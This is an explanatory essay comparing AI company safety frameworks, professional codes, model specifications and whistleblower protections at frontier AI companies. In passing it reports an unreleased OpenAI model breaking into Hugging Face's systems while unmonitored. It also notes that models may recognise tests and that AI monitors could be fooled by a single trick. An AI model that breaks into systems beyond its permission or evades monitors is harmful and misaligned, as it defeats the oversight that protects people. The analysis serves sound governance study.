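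Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years of progress in one. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computing power each year, and better methods make each unit three times as effective. Together these give a ninefold improvement per year. Two such years would give 9 × 9, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold improvement in one year, not an 18-fold one. This is also much more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

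In July, Anthropic added that the company crosses the threshold only if the overall pace of progress rises. If AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so that progress stays level, the company has not crossed it. Anthropic wanted to detect the point at which AI begins to improve itself faster and faster, and acknowledged that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic's Risk Report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the Risk Report, although most of the relevant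 researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold. Because this figure is so close to two, small choices about how to measure progress can determine whether the duties apply.

According to Zinner, Anthropic told US financial regulators in a filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The policy allows Anthropic to rely on expectations, which makes sense because evidence of faster progress arrives only after the research is done. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports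 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic must carry out ambitious security research, keep comprehensive records of its AI development, use AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour, and systematically test its models' goals. It must also publish its progress, with an outside review. The policy recommends much more for the industry as a whole, such as protection against malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Crossing the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to pause, but it may choose to. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that at the end of November the company paused the general release of new advanced models.

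### The OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two thresholds for each kind of risk. A model that reaches "High" must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the associated risks before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Safeguards matter at that stage because a model can do harm inside the company or be stolen.

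For cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. When the framework came out, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called this threshold extremely high. It also objected that OpenAI had not made clear how much assurance its safeguards against misuse had to provide. Less than 18 months later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra met it.

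Neither Anthropic, with Opus 4.6, nor OpenAI, with Astra, could confidently rule out that its model had crossed the relevant threshold. Anthropic treated Opus 4.6 as below the threshold and published a report. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI paused work on Astra while it gathered more evidence.

In the breach, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. If-then commitments are difficult in general because a company has to protect itself during the tests that are supposed to show how much protection it needs. OpenAI now requires constant monitoring when it trains its most capable models, which adds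 about 20% to the computing needed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the whole framework.

Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework. The third version, from September 2025, includes a level for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at comparable cost. The company sets alert thresholds below these levels so it can prepare a response before a model reaches them.

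| | Anthropic (version 3.4) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google DeepMind (version 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When safeguards are due | Depends on the threshold; some are only recommendations | Before release at High; during development at Critical | Before release; for some AI research levels, also before large-scale internal use |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and Trust | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
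| If competitors are careless | No promise to delay unless Anthropic is clearly ahead | May adjust its requirements if overall risk does not increase | May depend on whether others adopt similar measures |

In all three cases, the company's employees or bodies it has set up make the decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of OpenAI leaders. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews one report on what a model can do and another on the safeguards, then makes a recommendation. It cannot block a release itself. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

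OpenAI's clause on competitors most closely resembles Anthropic's old escape clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk does not increase. OpenAI starts from strict requirements and allows exceptions, whereas Anthropic now starts from lower requirements. The condition about overall risk could be hard to apply because OpenAI would have to estimate how much harm the other model would cause anyway.

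All three companies therefore make some of their safeguards depend on what the others do. If each waits for evidence that the others are being careful, none may adopt the stricter safeguards, even if all three would prefer that everyone did. More evidence about one another's safeguards would help, but the companies redact some of this information to protect themselves from competitors.

### What the frameworks borrow from nuclear power and aviation

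Nuclear engineers rely on defence in depth, which means placing several barriers between a hazard and the public in case one fails. In a typical reactor, the metal cladding around the fuel, the steel vessel and the containment building each hold back radioactive material. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, applies the same idea to AI. OpenAI isolates models from other systems during research, tests and monitors them when its own staff use them, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them. Anthropic's 2024 plans for ASL-3 had four layers: controls on who gets access, filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways round the filters.

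Barriers work best if a single event can't defeat them all. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power, and the tsunami it caused flooded the backup generators. AI safeguards may have a similar weakness, because many of the filters and monitors are AI models themselves, and the same trick may get past several of them.

The frameworks also borrow the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) acknowledges that safety cases inspired the company's methods. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August follows this pattern. Its section on misaligned AI makes eight numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and divides some of them into smaller claims that readers can check separately.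 It also lists weaknesses in the argument, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached one of its critical levels.

British nuclear operators write their own safety cases too, but an independent regulator assesses them and can refuse permission to operate. Anthropic's outside reviewers can publish their criticisms, but the company makes the final decision.

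AI companies lack the kind of numerical safety standard used in aviation. The maker of a large airliner has to show the regulator that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, which by convention means a probability of less than about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can estimate that probability by testing components and combining their failure rates. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for a model that might deceive its testers, so their frameworks use phrases such as "strong argument" and "sufficiently minimise".

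Aviation authorities also change their rules after accidents, as OpenAI began to do after the Hugging Face breach. An independent public body investigates serious accidents and publishes its findings so that every airline and manufacturer can learn from them.

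## What each kind of document covers and omits

Safety frameworks have tests and thresholds, which professional codes and AI principles lack, but they omit most of the ordinary harms that those documents cover. The table compares the three kinds of document, using the ACM and NSPE codes as examples of professional codes.

| | Professional codes | AI ethics principles | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
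| Whom it binds | Individual members or licence holders | Usually nobody in particular; sometimes the organisation that issued them | The company that wrote it |
| Catastrophic harm | Only through general duties to protect the public | Only through general values such as safety | The main subject, for a short list of risks |
| Everyday harm, such as bias and privacy loss | Covered by ACM; NSPE concentrates on physical safety and clients' confidentiality | The main subject | Mostly left out |
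| Honesty about a system's limits | ACM: disclose them to "the appropriate parties"; NSPE: truthful public statements | Transparency is among the commonest values, with varying meanings | Published test results or risk reports, often with parts removed |
| Competence | Work only in areas where you are competent | Seldom mentioned | Standards for tests, but usually no qualifications for staff |
| Duty to report danger | Yes, for the individual | Seldom mentioned | Some companies promise to inform a government; a few protect staff who report breaches |
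| Measurable thresholds | None | None | Some, mostly in words rather than numbers |
| Power to stop a release | A licensed engineer can withhold a seal where the law requires one; others can only object | None | Company leaders; in a few companies the board can overrule them |

Company safety frameworks cover few risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve of them for the non-profit SaferAI and found that nine monitored only two to four areas. The usual ones were weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI. Under the criteria OpenAI and Meta gave, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm had to be sudden or impossible to repair. A hiring program that is biased against older applicants would probably fail the last condition, because the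 harm builds up over many decisions and the employer can correct the program. These criteria are a sensible way to pick out catastrophes, but a company could follow its framework perfectly and still sell the hiring program.

A few frameworks cover more than catastrophic risks. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of these documents, NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise the risks of particular fields of use. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said it left out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it thought the research on them was immature.

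A company can cover what one document omits by publishing a second. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) lists the six AI principles the company adopted in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. These principles cover bias, and Microsoft's separate safety framework covers biological weapons.

Professional codes require individuals to be competent, but few AI developers have to accept such a code. The codes also require a person who notices a danger to report it, but that person usually can't stop the release. The executives who can stop it follow a framework that their own company wrote.

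### An invented release decision

Suppose a company has trained a language model that answers most questions on a test of laboratory biology. The company pays for a trial in which people without scientific training attempt laboratory tasks, half of them with the model's help. The people with the model do slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. The company therefore can't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. It wants to sell access over the internet while keeping the weights on its own computers.

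If the researcher who ran the trial belongs to ACM, its code requires her to describe the result honestly, including the uncertainty, and to report any sign of major risk. Clause 2.5 allows either release with frequent reassessment or no release. Reassessment has some value here, because making a weapon takes time and the company might notice a user's questions before an attack, but it doesn't help if the user gets complete instructions on the first day and never comes back. The code puts the public good first, so she has good grounds to recommend a delay. The code applies to her chief executive only if he is also a member.

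A licensed engineer on the same team would have a firmer duty if her managers overruled her, because NSPE's rule on notifying the authorities applies when life is in danger. But she would first have to decide whether an inconclusive trial counts as such a danger. The paramount clause doesn't specify whether she has to show that the model is dangerous or her managers have to show that it is safe. She also couldn't block the release by withholding her seal, since a language model doesn't need one.

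AI principles would give the company considerations to weigh but wouldn't settle whether to release the model. Of Microsoft's six principles, "reliability and safety" counts against release. "Inclusiveness" could count in favour, because a delay or a strict filter would also keep the model from students and doctors with good reasons to ask about disease. "Accountability" means that somebody must answer for the choice, but the word alone doesn't specify who.

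Safety frameworks are much more specific, though they would not all lead to the same result. A company that followed Anthropic's example would apply ASL-3 protections as a precaution. If its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approved, it could then release the model with filters on dangerous requests and strong security for the weights, but it would have to justify the remaining risk in a Risk Report.

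If OpenAI judged that a model had reached the company's "High" threshold, its leaders would decide whether the safeguards were sufficient. Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI's board could reverse that decision.

Meta's 2025 framework might not have applied, because its threshold covered only a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the attacks Meta had described. If a competitor's public model already gave attackers the same help, the new model would fall below the threshold, however dangerous both models were.

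The answer would also change if the company wanted to publish the weights, because users could then remove the filters. Publishing them would be hard to reconcile with ASL-3, which is partly meant to prevent theft of the weights.

None of the twelve frameworks specifies how much uncertainty is too much. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's August 2025 framework uses a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company states what probability of such harm it would accept. Suppose a company's experts estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance that releasing a model leads to an attack, and expect such an attack to kill 10,000 people, which averages out to ten deaths. An executive could call that chance negligible or intolerable without contradicting either framework.

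### SaferAI's assessment of twelve frameworks

The missing probability is one of many gaps that Stelling and colleagues found in an assessment published by SaferAI in December 2025. They looked at the twelve companies that had published a framework, as promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Six other companies had made the same promise but had not published one.

They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% meaning that its framework did not mention the subject. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. They weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four areas that counted equally. Two researchers did the first scoring and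 two more checked it.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind scored 20%.

| Area | Median | Best company | All the best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
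| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column shows the score of a hypothetical company. Stelling and colleagues took the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and combined these scores using the same weights. A company that copied every best practice of its peers would score 54%, three times the median.

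The frameworks were especially weak on risks nobody has thought of yet. Nine companies scored zero for promising to look for them, and the other three scored no more than 10%. OpenAI's first framework included a workstream for finding new kinds of risk, but the later version dropped it.

Measures against loss of control also scored poorly, with a median of 6%. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Anthropic promised an "affirmative case" that a very capable model was safe but gave no plan for producing one, and Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches". No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as that no more than 1% of attempts to bypass them succeed.

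Outside checks were also rare. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let external evaluators publish their findings without interference. Such a promise matters in the release example because an outside reviewer might be the only person able to tell the public that the trial was inconclusive.

Stelling and colleagues write that the low scores "may be natural" because AI risk management is so young. Nuclear power and aviation developed their practices over decades, often by learning from accidents, and the criteria are deliberately demanding. This explains some low scores better than others. A low score for risk analysis could reflect a lack of methods, because nobody may yet know how to estimate the probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. But the median company also scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and AI companies could appoint risk officers,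 internal auditors and board committees now, as banks and nuclear operators have long done.

Smaller companies sometimes did better than the leaders. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues considered the frontier scored highest. G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, scored 38% on governance, against 12% for Google DeepMind. These results call for caution because SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, and because it is easy for a company to make strict promises if it doesn't expect to build a model that would trigger them.

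The scores also measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. xAI promised to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. A company with careful internal procedures would score badly if it kept them private. The researchers did not judge whether thresholds were set at the right level, so a company could score well with one so high that a dangerous model would never reach it.

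Some companies made their wording vaguer during the study. Google DeepMind's second framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of substantial acceleration, while the third compared acceleration only with "historical rates". xAI changed several promises from "would" to "may". Neither company published a clear reason, so it is difficult to know whether they had learned something or wanted more freedom.

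Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, and Stelling and colleagues did not rescore it after the February 2026 rewrite. The rewrite would probably lower some parts of the score and raise others. Anthropic received 50% for its commitment to pause, which it has since dropped, but it now publishes regular Risk Reports and has agreed to more outside review.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers the period after the rewrite and grades nine companies from A to F. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, published it in July. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. xAI received a D, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba each a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral each an F.

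These grades can't be converted into SaferAI's percentages. The framework grade uses only four indicators, and the institute included companies that SaferAI had left out because they had no framework. Still, Anthropic came first and OpenAI second in both assessments. The institute also graded each company on "existential safety", its readiness for risks that could threaten all of humanity, and none scored above a D+. The Future of Life Institute's full report, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), credits Anthropic with a "comparatively established safety framework" but describes inadequate safety as a global problem.

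### Codes addressed to the model

Some companies have also written a fourth kind of document, which describes how the model should behave rather than how its makers should. Wikipedia's *Model specification (artificial intelligence)* calls these model specifications and gives OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude as the main examples. They typically explain which values a model should follow, what it should refuse to do, and whose instructions take priority in a conflict. Programmers write similar instruction files for coding agents on a single project, but a model's developer can also use the specification in training.

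The names of these documents can be confusing. On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft "Humanist AI Code of Conduct", which sounds like a professional code but contains rules for Microsoft's own MAI models. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). When Reuters interviewed Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, he called it a constitution of sorts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

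The draft ranks the code's instructions first, then the policies of the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's preferences. A model must never resist correction or shutdown, or hide its actions from human auditors. When it works alone, it needs a stopping condition agreed in advance and may not continue past it without new permission. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) highlights a rule that text from websites, files and other AI systems carries no authority by default. This would protect against an attacker who hides instructions for the model in a web page. If a model can finish a task only by seriously violating the code, it should fail the task.

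*Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) also lists outright bans, including those on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and sexually explicit content.

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a mixture of background values and explicit rules, which OpenAI revises as it learns from use. Anthropic's constitution relies more on explaining reasons to the model and has only a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on biological weapons.

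The companies also disagree about whether a model could be conscious or matter morally. Microsoft asserts that its AI is not conscious and rejects the idea that models might have rights or welfare, according to 凤凰网's *微软公布AI控制行为准则* (2026), a Chinese report of the Reuters interview. Anthropic says it is very uncertain whether Claude could be conscious or have moral status, so its constitution includes some things the company will try to do for Claude, such as explaining its reasoning and asking for Claude's feedback.

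Otherwise these texts contain few direct requirements for developers. They imply some work, since a company that wants a model to accept shutdown has to train it to do so and then test whether it does. The more specific rules make good tests. For example, an evaluator can give a model a stopping condition and see whether it stops. Microsoft also makes businesses that build on its models responsible for using them appropriately.

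Microsoft was not yet training its models on the draft code in September. It planned to revise the text after a six-week consultation and use it to guide development from 2027. Hennis notes that Microsoft describes the code as a "north star" that does not guarantee how its models perform today or replace safety, legal and governance processes. The code also does not apply to other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, so a customer who switches from an MAI model to another company's model within the same Microsoft product may lose the code's protection without noticing.

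A model can break such a rule without any person breaking one. The company can retrain the model, but nobody can fine it or expel it from a profession. On the day Microsoft published the draft, Suleyman told Fortune that AI companies should disclose how capable their models are to "responsible third parties" (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). That would be a duty for companies, so it belongs in a safety framework or a law rather than in rules for a model.

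A model specification would not settle the release example either. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all want their models to refuse to help with biological weapons. Suppose the company's model refuses 999 out of every 1,000 such requests in tests. The one it answers is a failure under the specification. At that rate, if users make 100,000 such requests, the model will answer about 100 of them. Somebody at the company still has to decide whether that is few enough to release the model.

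## Reporting dangers and refusing work inside an AI company

An employee who thinks her company is about to release a dangerous model usually can't stop it. She can tell her managers, tell somebody outside the company, refuse to work on the model, or leave. Professional codes give some guidance on these choices, but no professional society can stop the company from firing her for following that guidance.

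### What the codes require

Under principle 1.2 of AAAI's code, AI professionals must report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm". If their leaders don't act, "it may be necessary to 'blow the whistle'". AAAI adds that a misguided report can itself do harm, so professionals should assess the situation carefully before reporting. ACM's principle 1.2, which AAAI adapted, takes the same approach. Neither society explains how to tell when whistleblowing is necessary.

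Principle 1.7 of AAAI's code protects confidential information such as trade secrets and research data. It makes an exception for evidence that somebody has broken the law, the code or an organisation's own regulations, but a professional should give that evidence only to "appropriate authorities", which probably don't include newspapers. Because the exception covers an organisation's own regulations, the code lets an employee of a frontier AI company give an appropriate authority evidence that the company broke its written safety framework, even if it broke no law.

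AAAI also supports people who refuse work. Principle 2.6, which is mostly about competence, makes a professional's ethical judgement "the final guide in deciding whether to work on the assignment". But under principle 2.3, members must follow their employer's rules unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to, and anyone who breaks a rule must accept responsibility for it.

### When reporting is a duty and when it is a right

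NSPE's ethics board distinguished a duty to report from a right to report in Case 82-5. An engineer at a large defence contractor reviewed subcontractors' plans. He told his managers that one subcontractor's work would cause excessive cost and delay, and urged them to have it redesigned. They rejected his advice. When he persisted, they put a critical memo in his file, placed him on three months' probation and warned him that he could lose his job.

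NSPE concluded that the engineer had no ethical obligation to keep pressing his employer or to report the matter to the authorities, but had "an ethical right to do so as a matter of personal conscience". Had it been a duty, he would have broken the code by staying silent. NSPE's code makes reporting a duty when the public is in danger, and this engineer was complaining about wasted money. NSPE could have dismissed the case for that reason, but it thought large public expenditure affected the public's "welfare" enough to give him a right to pursue the matter. It warned that engineers who blow the whistle may well lose their jobs.

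NSPE reached different conclusions in three other cases, which it describes in NSPE's *Public Health and Safety*:

| Case | What the engineer knew | NSPE's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 82-5 | A subcontractor's plans would waste defence money | A right to report, but no duty |
| 89-7 | A client admitted in confidence that an occupied apartment building broke electrical and mechanical codes | Unethical not to tell the authorities |
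| 97-13 | A bridge wall looked defective near the site of a fatal crash | Ethical to leave this out of the final report, but he had to make sure the public agency followed it up |
| 18-5 | His own tests showed that a boiler maker's new valves and switches could be unsafe | Justified in going to a federal agency after his supervisor fired him |

The strength of the evidence explains most of the difference between the last three cases. In Case 97-13, a police officer had died when his car broke through the wall, so the danger was serious. But the engineer had only looked at the wall, and nothing suggested he was an expert on structures. NSPE regarded his view of the cause as speculation. In Case 89-7, the engineer wasn't an expert on electrical systems either, but the owner had told him about the violations.

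NSPE also found in Case 18-5 that the supervisor had acted unethically by firing the engineer. It could judge the supervisor because he was also a professional engineer. A manager at an AI company who fired someone for reporting a danger would usually not be subject to any professional code.

### A safety test cut short

Suppose a company plans six weeks of tests to find out whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The first three weeks produce nothing alarming. A manager then ends the tests so the model can go on sale on time, although the employee running them has not tried the hardest ones.

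Under AAAI's principle 1.2, she should tell the company's leaders. She doesn't need proof, because the duty covers any sign of a risk. If they ignore her, what she can do next depends largely on what the company has promised. If its safety framework requires the tests she didn't get to run, she has evidence that the company broke its own regulations, and principle 1.7 lets her take that evidence to an authority. If the framework only requires "adequate" testing, the manager can answer that three weeks were adequate, and she would have to base her case on the danger itself.

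If she were a licensed engineer, NSPE's duty to notify the authorities would apply only if life were in danger. A biological weapon clearly endangers life, but her evidence is weaker than that of the engineer at the boiler company, whose tests had found a fault. The manager cancelled the tests that might have given her similar evidence, and could now call her concern speculation, as in Case 97-13. Her best course is to report only what she knows: which tests the company planned, which it ran, and what the missing ones would have measured.

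In Case 61-10, NSPE treated the redesign of a commercial product as a business decision because public health and safety were not at stake. It would probably also let management decide whether to cancel tests of how well an AI model writes advertisements.

She could also refuse to help with the release. In Case 65-12, NSPE found that engineers who believed a product was unsafe were justified in refusing to help produce it, though NSPE recognised that they would probably lose their jobs.

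### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Until 2024, employees who left OpenAI had a strong financial reason to keep quiet about the company. In May that year, the news site Vox (quoted in Willison, 2024) reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or who broke it, could lose all the shares they had already earned, which were probably worth millions of dollars.

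OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said he had not known about the threat to people's shares. Gizmodo reported that documents leaked to Vox cast doubt on this, because Altman and other executives had signed papers containing such terms. In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), one of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman "had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about company practices.

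OpenAI changed its position within days of the first report. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI told former staff it had never cancelled anyone's earned shares and never would. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released former employees from it, unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

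In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised employees for raising concerns with federal regulators. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they also said the agreements made employees give up their right to federal whistleblower payments.

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The signatories argued that the companies knew far more than the public about the dangers of their systems and had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks came from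 conduct that was still legal.

The signers asked companies to commit to dropping agreements that forbid criticism about risk and to setting up a way for staff to contact the board, regulators and an independent organisation anonymously. Companies would also let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets, and would not punish people who published confidential information after other routes had failed. The signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should try it first.

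This is close to AAAI's position, which also expects people to raise concerns with their leaders before they blow the whistle. The signers went further and wanted the public to hear confidential information as a last resort. They did not mention AAAI, ACM or any other professional code, although principle 1.2 would have supported much of their argument.

### Company reporting policies

OpenAI introduced an anonymous hotline in April 2024, before the exit agreements became public. It later published its Raising Concerns Policy, which forbids retaliation. OpenAI says employees may also report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general.

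Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised an earlier version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy for sending reports through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. It added that most employees could be dismissed at any time and would then lose large future payouts. OpenAI has since expanded the policy, which now has separate procedures for misconduct and for AI safety concerns. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, had assessed the 2024 version and sent its findings to OpenAI's leaders. Its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new version the most comprehensive policy among frontier AI companies.

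Anthropic has published a narrower policy, which covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI points out that this is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not made public. However, the published policy seems to be open to outside research partners and organisations that test Anthropic's models.

Anthropic gave its staff an updated policy in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. The update added more ways to report and aligned the policy with version 3.0 of the safety framework. It also let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach, which would help the employee in the example, who may not know whether the framework required the cancelled tests. But the usefulness of a policy for reporting breaches depends on what the framework promises. Since Anthropic dropped its general promise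 to pause, an employee who thinks a model's safeguards are not ready has to find another commitment that the company has broken.

Drew suggests in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's changes could put pressure on other companies to follow. Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Publishing a policy may not be enough, since AIWI reports evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their employer's policy.

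### California's whistleblower protections

California's SB 53, adopted in September 2025, gives certain employees of frontier model developers protections that a company cannot remove by rewriting its own reporting policy. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting dangers or make them sign contracts that prevent it. The relevant clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk or has violated SB 53.

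SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The institute objects that few employees could work out whether a new kind of risk meets this definition, and that a danger to 49 people would not. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant harm to even one person.

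The protection for reporting catastrophic risks also covers only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. A court may have to decide whether this means a small safety team or everybody who works on security. The protection also excludes contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. This is a serious omission because AI companies often hire contractors to test their models.

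Any employee, however, can report a violation of the law, and SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to disregard its own published framework. The employee whose tests the manager cancelled would be best protected if the framework had specifically promised those tests, because she could then report the broken promise without estimating how many people the model might kill. A vague framework would protect her less, because she would have to show reasonable cause to believe in a danger that nobody had finished measuring.

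If the company punished her and she sued, she would first have to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her even if she had not reported. A court could order the company to stop retaliating during the case. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which the institute considers far too little to deter companies with revenues above $500 million. The damages an employee might win could be a stronger deterrent.

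Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause. Someone who makes an honest report on thin evidence could therefore be unprotected if the company identified her.

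SB 53 meets some of the demands in the "Right to Warn" letter:

| What the signers asked for in 2024 | What SB 53's whistleblower clause provides |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risk | No agreements that stop covered employees from reporting to authorities or inside the company |
| An anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent organisation | An anonymous internal channel, with quarterly reports to directors, and a state hotline; no independent organisation |
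| Freedom to raise concerns with the public | Nothing |
| No punishment for publishing confidential information as a last resort | Nothing |

European Union law also protects whistleblowers at frontier AI companies, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff of these companies (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several competing AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They also wrote that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", not that anyone slow down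 yet.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved that day, counts 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By the next day there were more than 1,200, according to Fortune (2026). Unlike most employee protests, this one had support from the top. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Even so, almost a quarter of the people on the first day's list withheld their names.

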